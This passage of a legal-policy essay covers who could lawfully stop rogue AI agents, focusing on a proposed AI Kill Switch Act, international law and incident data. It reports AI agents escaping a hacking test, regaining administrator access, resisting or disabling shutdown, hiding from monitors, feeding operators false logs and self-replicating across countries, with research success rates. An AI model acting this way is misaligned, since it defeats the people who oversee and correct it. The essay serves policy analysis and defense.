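Since 2004, private plaintiffs have had standing (the right to sue) under this law only if they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. That requirement could block a claim about a future catastrophe, but the California Supreme Court made it easier for organizations to meet in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023). The court held that an association can count staff time it diverted to fighting a practice as a loss, as long as that time wasn't spent on the lawsuit itself. A nonprofit that has moved staff onto AI safety because of the companies'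 conduct might qualify. The state's attorney general can sue under the same law without showing any loss.

The harder problem is the order the nonprofits want. California courts can decline to issue an injunction under this law if doing so would require them to decide complicated economic policy that belongs with the legislature or an agency. Deciding how capable an AI model may become looks like that kind of question. The companies can also point out that Congress and California have both considered AI safety at length and that neither has banned frontier development.

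The companies' public warnings are unusually helpful to the plaintiffs, since a defendant can hardly call a danger fanciful when its own chief executive has described it. But a warning about the technology in general doesn't show that any particular company is acting unfairly. As in the deepwater drilling case, a judge would probably want evidence about each defendant before stopping all of them. The record of OpenAI's escaped agents is much more specific than anything known about some of the other defendants.

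A narrower injunction would have a better chance. For example, a judge could bar one company from running hacking tests on a network connected to the internet without deciding whether anyone should build more powerful models. That wouldn't give the nonprofits what they are seeking, but it would address something that has already gone wrong.

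## The proposed AI Kill Switch Act

No federal statute gives an official the power specifically to stop AI systems. On July 23, 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would give the Secretary of Homeland Security that power. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) would require the largest AI companies to be able to stop their models and let the Secretary order them to do so. The EU's "stop" button rule covers only the ability to stop a system, and the June letter to Anthropic contained only an order to stop.

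### Which companies and models it would cover

The bill mainly concerns "covered technology", meaning an AI system whose development used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at current American cloud prices. A company is covered if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates' revenue. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

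A literal reading of the revenue test would exclude a model released in June 2026, because that model earned nothing in 2025. The test works only if it counts revenue from all of a company's large models together, which is presumably what the sponsors meant.

The CyberScoop commentary *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* objects that revenue and computing power are poor measures of how dangerous an agent is. That's fair, since a smaller company's model could do just as much damage in a hospital's network. But CISA, the cybersecurity agency through which the Secretary would act, would have to update both definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after, taking the systems' capabilities into account. The commentary also says CISA would have too much discretion. It would be hard to improve the measures without giving CISA more discretion,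 unless Congress writes a better measure itself.

Covered companies would have to be able to do four things:

- stop a model from producing answers;
- cut off its users;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary considers risky;
- shut the system down.

When CISA writes the detailed rules, it must also consider milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving the services that depend on it to an earlier version.

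### What counts as an incident

The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

1. Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down a covered system, or interference with one.
2. Conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
3. Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
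4. A loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure and gaining unauthorized access to its own model weights.

Only the second definition requires harm. If the agent attacking the hospital ran on a covered model, it would probably meet the fourth definition as soon as it started overwriting drug orders, even if no patient had been injured. But an agent that deleted the wrong folder and then hid the deletion from its monitor might also qualify, under the third and fourth definitions.

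Deliberate misuse is harder to classify. If a criminal tells an agent to attack a hospital and it does, the operator intended the goal and the developer did not. The words "developer or operator" could be read to include or exclude this case.

### An order, step by step

1. The Secretary consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and determines that a covered incident has occurred. The other two don't have to agree.
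2. The Secretary may order the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, which could mean suspending one account or shutting down the whole system.
3. As soon as practicable, the company preserves the model weights and the records of the system's operation, notifies operators and users where it can, and confirms that it has carried out the order.
4. CISA checks this through an audit, an inspection or another forensic review. The Secretary also reports to Congress, though the bill sets no deadline for the report.
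5. The company has 48 hours from the order to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The order stays in force in the meantime.
6. The Secretary has five days to decide. If there is no decision by then, the request fails.
7. The company can ask the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit to review the order, within 60 days of receiving it.

In the op-ed *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026), the bill's sponsor says a shutdown is for use "only when nothing less will do". Under the bill's looser standard, the Secretary has to match the action to the incident, but doesn't have to show that a milder action would fail or to weigh the damage the shutdown itself might do.

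An order under the bill would have no expiry date, unlike an emergency order over the electricity grid, and the bill sets no procedure for lifting an order. A company that had fixed its model would have to persuade the Secretary to withdraw the order or wait for the court.

A company that disobeyed an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. Other violations, such as not having the required shutdown ability, could cost up to $2 million a day. At the higher rate, 25 days of fines would equal a year's covered revenue for a company that had just reached the revenue threshold. But the Secretary must first give notice and a chance for a hearing, so the fine would probably come long after the emergency. If a company refused outright, a lawsuit by the Attorney General would be quicker, because a judge could order the company to comply at once. The bill doesn't let officials enter a data center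 and turn off the servers themselves.

If a "technical defect" causes a violation and the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it, the bill treats the violation as if it had never happened. The sponsors probably had minor compliance failures in mind, but as written, this exception might also protect a company whose kill switch failed during an emergency and was repaired three weeks later.

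### Whether it would have covered the July intrusion

The press release *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to both the Hugging Face intrusion and the June dispute over Anthropic's models. The emergency power probably would not have applied to either.

The bill covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. In the July intrusion, OpenAI's agents escaped while taking a structured test of their hacking ability, so CyberScoop's commentary concludes that the bill leaves out the scenario that prompted it.

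The opposite reading relies on the bill's definition of red-teaming, which covers only testing "in a controlled environment". The agents' environment was no longer controlled once they reached the internet, and breaking into Hugging Face was never part of the test. On this reading, the exclusion covers only what happens inside the test, before the agents got out.

The second reading fits the sponsors' purpose better, but the bill does not define "other structured testing" or require it to take place in a controlled environment. The Secretary could argue that the word "other" limits the phrase to tests that resemble red-teaming. A company facing $20 million a day would argue the opposite. The text that Lieu's office posted is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role, so whoever drafted the exclusion probably did not have an escape from a test in mind. Congress could settle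 the question by adding that the exclusion ends when a system leaves its test environment.

Even on the broader reading, the Secretary could not have stopped the break-in, because nobody knew whom to send an order to until a week after it ended. The bill's 15-day deadline for reporting an incident starts only when the company becomes aware of it. CISA's audit might have been more useful, since it could have found the version of the prototype that OpenAI at first failed to shut down.

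The June case fits the bill's definition of a covered incident even less well. Officials feared what people might do with Fable, but the model hadn't sabotaged a shutdown, caused deaths, concealed anything or pursued a goal of its own. With no covered incident to cite, officials would probably still have used export law, which the bill would not prevent.

### Agents beyond the developer's reach

Orders under the bill go only to covered companies. A cloud company that sells access to a large model might be covered, but one that only rents out servers would not be, even if it could stop the agent faster than anyone else.

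In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which a mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model's weights, adapts the model for commercial hacking work, and runs it in leased data center space. The resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals, and feeds the firm false logs. The developer has no control over the agent or the hardware, so it couldn't carry out an order that the bill would let the Secretary send it. The firm would probably earn too little to be covered by the bill, and the data center wouldn't be covered either. The paper concludes that if private firms don't act voluntarily, the realistic route to a shutdown is through the courts. It criticizes current proposals for concentrating on who should decide and neglecting how to carry out the decision.

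*AI Kill Switches*, by Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues (2026), lists what an official would have to find out before issuing an order: where the incident is coming from, the least disruptive way to stop it, who controls that method and how to reach them, and how to verify the result. The bill's audits help with the last of these. For the rest, the bill assumes that the developer is the right party to turn to. That's often right, because the most capable closed models run on servers that the developer controls or rents. If the hospital's agent depended on one of these models, the Secretary could have the developer suspend the operator's account without affecting other customers.

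Rep. Ted Lieu said in August that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, which anyone can download and run (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). He called them a "difficult problem" because users can change them however they like once a company has released them. He didn't rule out including them later, and CISA would have to consider how companies release their weights whenever it updated the definitions. But even a broader definition would achieve little against copies already on other people's computers.

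The other gap is that the Secretary could act only after an incident had happened, whereas South Korea's emergency shutdown power is for preventing imminent harm. Concealment counts as an incident even if nobody has been hurt, but the Secretary still could not act on a newly discovered flaw, or on evidence that human thieves had stolen a model's weights. CISA could require companies to have tools ready for use when there is a "credible risk" of an incident, but the bill does not expressly let the Secretary order their use at that stage.

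### The case for a federal shutdown power

Supporters' simplest argument is that no American law guarantees that an AI company can stop its own most powerful systems. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, makes this point in the sponsors' press release. Companies are building tools to stop their systems anyway, but they choose how good the tools are. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, OpenAI's staff must now pause an agent's activity after a serious alert unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI introduced this rule and new monitoring only after the Hugging Face breach. It says the monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

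Lieu writes that in June government officials had to improvise with a trade law that gave them no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown, and that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure". He notes that regulators can already pull contaminated food, dangerous toys and defective cars off the market. The comparison supports giving someone the power to stop an AI system, though regulators usually have more time to recall a product than to stop a running agent.

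Some supporters expect the industry to benefit. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, another advocacy group, argues that developers who can reliably stop their agents will win customers in riskier markets. ControlAI, which also backs the bill, wants governments to be able to stop several companies at once (ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'*). The bill would only partly allow this, because the Secretary could order a company to act only over a covered incident involving that company.

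The sponsors also cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. According to the press release, the question was about companies being able to stop their models, so the poll is weaker evidence that voters want the Secretary of Homeland Security to decide when companies stop them.

### The switch as a target

CyberScoop's commentary compares the bill to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in government access. Within a year, researchers found a flaw that let others abuse that access. The commentary argues that a required kill switch would likewise be a deliberate weakness that attackers could exploit.

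The comparison is weaker than it looks because the company would operate the switch and the government would hold no key. Companies that host their own models can already take them offline, as Anthropic did in June, so the supposed vulnerability largely exists today. Still, a hacker who stole the right employee's credentials or sent a convincing fake order could cut off a service that millions of people use. Unlike the British proposal, the bill doesn't require a secure channel for sending orders.

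An AI system might also interfere with the switch. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* notes that models have already been caught trying to copy themselves elsewhere, hide their motives and disable shutdown mechanisms. In July, agents at OpenAI regained administrator access to its systems. Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an op-ed against the bill, is therefore too dismissive when it treats a rogue AI that changes the passwords and locks out its controllers as science fiction. The risk of interference is a reason to keep the switch on systems that the agents can't reach, but it isn't an argument against having one.

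Detection may be the harder problem, because the Secretary can't act on an incident that nobody has noticed. Axios reports that in ten trials of 40 simulated attacks, Anthropic's monitoring missed 20 of the attacks every time and caught only eight every time.

### Services that depend on the model

Shutting down a popular model could do more harm than the incident that prompted it. CyberScoop's commentary cites banks, power grids and water systems, which are coming to rely on AI agents. It adds that foreign governments will be reluctant to use American agents if Washington can have them switched off, a fear already leading Europe to look for alternatives.

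The bill deals with essential services mainly by requiring CISA, when it writes its rules, to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and the use of backup systems. The section on emergency orders doesn't repeat that instruction. Customers would get notice only after the order, so a hospital that used the model to check prescriptions might learn of the shutdown when the checks stopped working. Only the AI company may ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the bill provides no compensation. Congress could improve this with two small changes, requiring the Secretary to consider dependent services before each order and letting the most affected customers ask for an exemption.

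### Who decides, and what gets shut off

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) calls it "dangerously unclear" who would activate an AI kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified.

The bill's answer to the first of these is clear but debatable. The Secretary, a political appointee, would find the facts, issue the order and then rule on the company's objection to it. The administration has also been in open conflict with Anthropic, one of the companies concerned. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful AI Models?* reports that the Pentagon tried to blacklist Anthropic under a procurement law previously reserved for foreign adversaries, and that a federal judge found this was probably unlawful retaliation for protected speech. A Secretary looking for a pretext to issue an order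 might find one, because the bill requires only a single episode of concealment and developers regularly publish examples of their models misbehaving.

An order issued under the bill would have more safeguards than the June letter had: a stated ground, a report to Congress and a right to judicial review. But the bill leaves export controls in place, so an official who wanted to avoid judicial review could still use them. A clause making the bill's procedure the only way to halt a model in the United States would prevent this.

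The bill is less clear about what would be shut off. Its definition of an AI system includes both a model and software that uses one to act autonomously, so an order could apply to a single agent product or to the model behind thousands of them. The company must be able to suspend one account or one pattern of use, which in June might have meant blocking the jailbreak technique without cutting off other users. Whether the Secretary would choose that narrower option depends on how courts interpret "proportionate", and the first company to test the question in court would be offline while it waited for a ruling.

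### The bill's status and its rivals

The official record lists the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) as introduced in the House. Lieu wanted it passed this year. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. In mid-September, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the chance of action before the November elections was essentially gone.

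Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a different version called the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require a kill switch in every advanced model sold in the United States but let the company decide when to use it. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy asked the Senate on September 16 to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first. Kennedy rejected that as a further delay.

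Kennedy's version avoids the danger of political abuse, but it wouldn't help with a company that refuses to act. Senate negotiators, by contrast, have a draft that would let the government block unsafe models, impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Senators Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley also have AI bills, and Sanders's would ban superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of the three senators' bills.

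Representative Thomas Kean has introduced his own kill-switch legislation in the House. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, describes a separate Moran bill that would make developers report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days. If Congress passed both of Moran's bills unchanged, a company could have to report the same incident to two departments on different deadlines, and only one of those departments could order it to stop.

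## Four rogue agents and who could lawfully stop each one

Neither the House bill nor any of its rivals is law, so anyone stopping a rogue agent today would need to use an older power. The table applies the five questions to the main older powers and, for comparison, to the House bill.

| Power | Who may act | What they may do | What they must know first | Speed | Review, and who pays for mistakes |
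|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Anyone, on their own machines | Block, unplug, cancel passwords | Nothing | Minutes | No review; owners bear their own losses |
| Hosting contract | The host | Suspend a customer | Usually a reasonable belief in a security risk | Minutes, once the host decides | The customer bears most of the loss |
| Counter-drone law | Named federal agencies and certified police | Track, take over, seize or destroy a drone | A credible threat | Seconds, after preparation | Federal audits and fines; the July rule gives owners no compensation |
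| Remote search warrant | Investigators, with a judge's approval | Search, seize and copy; judges have also allowed deletion | Probable cause | 38 days to 11 months for botnets | A judge beforehand; Rule 41 provides no compensation |
| Injunction | A judge, at the request of a victim or the government | Order a company to stop a system or cut off a server | Usually a likely win and harm that money can't repair | About a day at best | Appeal; a private plaintiff normally posts a bond |
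| Emergency statutes | The President or a cabinet secretary | Close a network, block foreign-linked property or cut power | An emergency of the kind the statute describes | Hours, in theory | Courts afterward; only some statutes compensate owners |
| Export-control letter | The Commerce Department | Forbid exports without a license | A risk of foreign military or intelligence use | Under five hours in June 2026 | Little court review; no compensation |
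| Permit suspension | The FAA or California's DMV | Ground aircraft or restrict driverless cars | An air-safety emergency or an imminent hazard | 3 to 22 days after the incident | A court or an agency hearing; the company bears the loss |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | The Secretary of Homeland Security | Order a large developer to suspend an account or shut a system down | A covered incident | Untested | Reconsideration, then a federal appeals court; no compensation |

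Outside wartime, counter-drone law and the remote search warrant are the main powers in the table that let someone directly disable another party's system. Most of the others cover a party's own machines and customers, or let an official order a company to act. Which power applies to an agent depends largely on whose computers it runs on.

### An agent on its developer's own servers

Suppose a developer's agents start extra copies of themselves inside the company's data center and hide them from the staff. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) calls this a "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run autonomously without any human's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies in early 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start one. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR expected more robust rogue deployments to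 become "substantially more plausible in the coming months."

The developer may shut the agents down immediately, because it owns or rents the servers. It may also let software make the decision. OpenAI has told Axios that it wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues." The difficulty is technical, since a powerful AI system runs across many machines and switching off one may not stop it. In July, OpenAI took nine days from the start of containment to shut down the last version of its prototype. Perez notes that the company could also have cut the agents' means of communication, a shared store of software components that they were supposed to read but not change.

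Stopping the agents becomes legally difficult if the company's managers don't believe the alarm. An employee who does believe it may warn the authorities, and Perez describes laws in California and Connecticut that protect safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. But the authorities would have little legal basis to act. The FBI needs probable cause to believe someone has committed a crime, and agents that have taken over only their developer's machines have not broken into anyone else's. A company that wants its agents left running won't report an intrusion either.

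Therefore, usually no one outside the company has the authority to stop the agents until they attack somebody else. The victim can then seek an injunction, which takes about a day, and the FBI can apply for a warrant. Before an attack, worried officials can do little more than call the company, unless they find a foreign connection, as the Commerce Department did in June.

### A customer's agent on a rented cloud server

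The agent overwriting the hospital's drug orders belongs to a customer of a cloud company. Existing law handles this case better than its reputation suggests. The cloud company may suspend the customer's account within minutes under its contract. If the agent depends on a model that runs on the developer's servers, the developer can usually suspend the customer's access to the model. The hospital should ask for both suspensions, since stopping only the program or the model may leave the other running.

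If the host does nothing, the hospital can sue the unknown operator under the CFAA and ask a judge to order the host to cut off the server. The FBI can apply for an ordinary warrant by telephone. The FBI should not need the weeks its botnet operations took, because the server is at a known address and the host's staff know how to switch it off.

Investigators have good reason to let those staff do it. In June 2011, FBI agents interested in one customer of DigitalOne, a Swiss hosting company, removed equipment from a data center in Virginia. According to the company, the servers they took were used by dozens of customers, and the websites of the publisher Curbed went offline. Cloud companies now routinely run programs for several customers on one machine, so removing the hardware is an even worse way to stop one agent.

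No federal official can simply order the host to act. If the host hesitates to cut off an important customer, the hospital must go to court, and the agent may delete many appointments in a day. The host can also stop the agent only on its own machines. If the operator or the agent has opened accounts with three other cloud companies, the hospital must persuade each of them as well.

### Downloaded weights and an owner who refuses

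Suppose a small company in Nevada downloads a model's weights, builds an agent and runs it on a server in its office. The agent breaks into hospital computer systems looking for data to sell. The owner knows this but thinks the hospitals are exaggerating, and refuses to switch the agent off.

The developer can't help, because the model doesn't run on its servers, and no cloud host is involved. The company's internet provider may be able to disconnect the company under its terms of service, but it doesn't have to. Disconnection would isolate the agent without stopping it.

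The owner's refusal helps the FBI because the owner will find it hard to pass off the next intrusion as an accident. Investigators know the building and the district, so they can apply for a warrant and seize the server, perhaps within hours. They may be able to enter and disconnect it without a warrant if patients are in immediate danger. The CFAA also lets the government seek forfeiture of equipment used in a violation, which would keep the owner from getting the server back.

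A hospital could also get an injunction against the company, and an owner who ignored it would risk fines or jail for contempt. The police can find the person running the computer and take the machine, although this case is often treated as the hardest one for an AI kill switch because no order to the developer would be useful.

The law is much weaker if the agent causes harm without doing anything that looks like a crime. For example, the agent might place thousands of genuine orders for a scarce drug, so that hospitals run out. The FBI would have little to put in a warrant application. A state attorney general might ask a court to treat the agent as a public nuisance, but no established case law supports using that doctrine against a program, and the owner would fight the suit.

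Taking the server also leaves the weights available to everyone else. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 specialized chips to train may run on only a few. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The owner could start again on another machine, and the FBI would need a new warrant to take that one.

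### Copies on hijacked machines in several countries

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the nonprofit Palisade Research, shows how an agent could spread across borders. The researchers started a small open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, on a rented machine in Canada and gave it one prompt telling it to break into a target computer, steal the login details and install a working copy of itself there. It did so on a machine in the United States. That copy then broke into a machine in Finland, and the next copy into one in India, each through a different security flaw. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the prompt. The researchers then ended the test, though the last copy could have continued.

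The conditions favored the agent. Each target had one easy flaw and no other defenses, and the researchers had arranged for each copy to find the next target. They had also told the agent to spread, so the test measured its ability to spread, not whether it would do so without being told. In separate laboratory runs, the model copied itself in 33 percent of the runs it didn't refuse. A larger Qwen model succeeded in 19 percent of its first attacks, and its copies succeeded in 9 percent at the second step and 6 percent at the third.

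These rates were rising quickly. Excluding refusals, Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 percent of runs, and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 81 percent. Both were installing copies of a Qwen model, because their own weights stay with Anthropic. Stronger models have come out since.

Every machine in the chain had a data-center chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Home routers and most personal computers, which make up the usual botnet, couldn't run such a copy. Many self-sufficient copies would therefore be in data centers, where a host might be able to switch them off. An agent's program needs far less computing power if it can call a model running elsewhere, so it could spread to smaller machines. But cutting off that model would disable every copy that relies on it.

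In the United States, each machine's owner may wipe it, hosting providers may suspend accounts, and the FBI may use a remote search warrant, as it does against botnets. But the FBI's botnet cleanups took weeks or months to prepare, while the copies in the experiment took less than an hour each, on average.

Abroad, nobody has authority over the whole group. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that once self-copying agents are loose, no party can enforce a shutdown everywhere, because no authority exists to coordinate everyone. Perez gives the closest precedent, the Conficker worm, which began spreading in November 2008. Antivirus companies, domain registries and internet providers worked together to contain it. One participant later said the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

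### What other states' sovereignty rules out

American law itself does little to stop the government from disabling a copy in Finland. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico from a search by American agents. Under 10 U.S.C. 394, the Secretary of Defense may conduct cyber operations to defend the country when "appropriately authorized". The military could therefore act where the FBI's warrants don't apply, although Congress clearly wrote the statute with foreign powers in mind.

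International law is the greater obstacle. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice stated that a country may not exercise its power on another's territory without a rule that permits it. American police who send a deletion command to a server in Helsinki are arguably exercising American power in Finland. France holds that entering French computer systems without permission can violate its sovereignty. The United Kingdom denies that sovereignty by itself prohibits such operations. The Pentagon's general counsel took a similar position in 2020, finding too little consistent state practice to support a general ban. On the British view, quietly removing a rogue copy might not break international law, but the person who did it could still face prosecution under Finnish law.

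Acting with consent avoids the dispute. Members of the Convention on Cybercrime must keep a contact point open at all hours and can ask one another to preserve data quickly. The convention also lets investigators obtain data stored in another member country if someone with lawful authority to disclose it agrees. These provisions don't let one country delete programs in another. China and Russia aren't members, so the United States would need some other arrangement with them.

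If a government refused or didn't answer, the United States might plead necessity. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions in Article 25 of its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril" and must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other country. The International Court of Justice has accepted necessity as part of customary law. Germany and the Netherlands have said it can justify cyber operations.

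The plea of necessity would be difficult to use against a rogue agent. If the Finnish police could wipe the server themselves, an American operation wouldn't be the only way to stop the agent. A country also can't rely on necessity if it contributed to the danger, and Finland might argue that the United States did so by letting a company release the model without safeguards. That argument might fail because the Commission's commentary requires a substantial contribution, but the American government couldn't count on it failing. Arbitrators who considered Argentina's financial crisis of 2001 reached opposite conclusions about necessity on much the same facts. Article 27 also leaves open whether a country that succeeds with the plea must pay for the damage.

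Countermeasures fit even less well. These are otherwise illegal acts that a country may take in response to another country's breach of international law. They must be proportionate and aim to make the other country comply with its obligations. Finland hasn't breached any obligation merely because somebody's agent hijacked a server there.

The United States would have to show that Finland knew about the agent and failed to act. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a country must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. Governments disagree about whether this duty is binding in cyberspace, and UN experts have listed a version of it among voluntary norms. Even if it is binding, the actions of an agent released by accident may not count as one state violating another's rights. Countermeasures are much easier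 to justify against a government that shelters a hacking group than against one that hasn't noticed an infected server.

Gruetzemacher concludes that dealing with an AI system entrenched in several countries will require either coordination or unilateral violations of sovereignty. Coordination is realistic for a handful of copies in friendly countries, because French and American police have already worked together against the PlugX malware. As the number of countries grows, so do the legal risk and the chance that one of them will refuse to cooperate.

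### Whether anyone could find every copy

All of this assumes investigators know where the copies are. Gruetzemacher distinguishes containing an agent (depriving it of computers, networks or power) from neutralizing it (making sure it can't come back). An adversarial agent might leave dormant copies on many devices and start again when officials restore service. Officials would then have to keep networks disconnected while they searched, and the harm to everyone using those networks would grow.

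Investigators could start by looking for specialized chips. Barnett notes that relatively few large data centers hold the vast majority of these chips, measured by computing power. But smuggling leaves some chips out of official records, and improved methods reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. Estimates of that improvement range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. If it continues, people could train dangerous models on clusters too small for governments to monitor. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt AI development, and the paper is mostly about preventing dangerous models. Its points about chips and copying would still apply to a search for copies of a less dangerous model.

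In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rated the tools such a search would need. They found no technological hurdle to inspecting data centers or restricting the chips inside them. They gave their lowest rating to monitoring consumer machines and to tracking chips by remote signals built into the hardware. Governments could therefore search large, known facilities much more easily than the places where a copy would be hardest to find.

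Controls built into the chips might make the search unnecessary. Perez describes proposals for processors that would stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator periodically renewed their authorization. A hidden copy would stop when its chip's authorization ran out, even if nobody had located it. But chips already in use would lack this control, and whoever ran the renewal system could also shut down many systems other than rogue agents.

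The remaining options are extreme. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines shutting down the whole internet, setting off electromagnetic pulses high above the earth, and sending specialized AI after the rogue system. Such pulses come from nuclear explosions, which the 1963 test ban treaty forbids in the atmosphere and in space. A pulse or an internet shutdown would also harm hospitals, which are among the places one would be trying to protect.

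### A counter-drone law for agents

Officials who can find a copy may still lack the authority to disable it. Congress could write an exception like the one for drones. It would begin with "notwithstanding" and list the laws that officials might otherwise break:

- the CFAA, which forbids entering the server and killing the program;
- the Stored Communications Act, which forbids getting into stored messages without authorization;
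- the wiretap and pen-register laws, which restrict reading the traffic between copies;
- state laws on computer crime and trespass.

The CFAA already exempts authorized police work, so the FBI mainly lacks authorization. The new law would have to grant a power as well as lift prohibitions.

The power to stop a rogue agent should go to a few trained federal teams, since responsibility for one rarely falls to any single police department. The law should let the host's engineers help because they know the machine, unlike the drone rule, which keeps contractors out.

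The trigger could be a credible threat, as with drones. An official would need specific reasons to believe that a program was causing serious harm or was about to, that its operator couldn't or wouldn't stop it, and that the host couldn't do so in time. The official wouldn't have to show that anyone had committed a crime, which would help when nobody intended the agent to break in. The drone rule's other conditions would work well here too, especially the requirements to use the least disruptive method and to report within 48 hours.

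Congress can't override the Fourth Amendment, so a team that entered a private server would still need a warrant unless an exception applied. A command that stopped one program without reading any files might be easier to defend as reasonable than a search of the disk.

The comparison with drones is weakest on identifying the target. A drone is one object, and an officer can usually see it and the people underneath. Even so, the military destroyed a friendly drone near El Paso that it could see. An agent may be a hundred copies under different file names, on machines that also run a dentist's appointments or a school's payroll, and if one copy is deleted, another can replace it within the hour. Aviation authorities also keep records of approved flights, but nobody has a list of legitimate agents to check against.

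Officials would also have trouble approving equipment for stopping agents. They can test a drone jammer beforehand because if it works on one drone of a given model, it will probably work on the next. But agents built on the same model may use different software and behave differently on each machine, so a stop command that is harmless on one server might corrupt a database on another.

A drone-style law would therefore suit a server that runs little except the agent and whose owner doesn't respond. It would be dangerous as a general permission to pursue copies across shared machines. Congress could reduce the danger by requiring officials to ask the host to act first, though the host can often stop the agent without any new power to enter computers.

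### What was missing in 1,213 incidents

Whether new powers would help depends partly on whether past failures came from a lack of legal authority or of technical means. Perez looked for an answer in the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms and near harms from AI. Its May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents dating back to 2003. He used 80 of them to develop his questions and had two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400.

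Both models read the same summary and up to eight reports on each incident. They labeled each incident by whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, had stopped the system, and what else could have stopped it. Perez resolved their disagreements using fixed rules and decided some hard cases himself. He dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, which left 1,213.

Nothing interrupted the system in 972 of these cases, or about 80 percent. Companies and other private institutions accounted for 76 of the 241 stops, officials for 58, courts for 41, infrastructure providers such as cloud companies for 34, and built-in technical cutoffs for 32.

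In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody could have stopped the system but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but something was missing:

| Incidents | Legal authority missing | Technical means missing |
|---|---|---|
| All 632 | 506 | 126 |
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| Agentic systems, with any kind of harm | 5 | 30 |

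The overall result supports new legal powers, but the last two rows, physical harm and agentic systems, are evidence against them. In those cases, people usually had no means of stopping the system, so the legal power to order a stop would not have helped.

The totals greatly overstate how much evidence the data contain about rogue agents. Perez counts driverless cars and patrol robots as agentic, and only six of the 30 agentic systems without a technical means of stopping them were software agents. He found just two incidents in which a system resisted being stopped. In one, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer in 2022. In the other, the chatbot Grok kept returning to a political topic after its operators first tried to correct it.

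The classification is also weak on the most important questions. The two models agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60 percent of incidents. Perez chose 24 hard or serious cases on which they had agreed, re-examined them, and changed the classification of five. He has no agreement figure for the choice between missing law and missing technology. He also classified deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps by rule, which accounts for much of the 506. Someone who thinks platforms have no reliable way to screen out such material would classify many of those cases as technical gaps instead.

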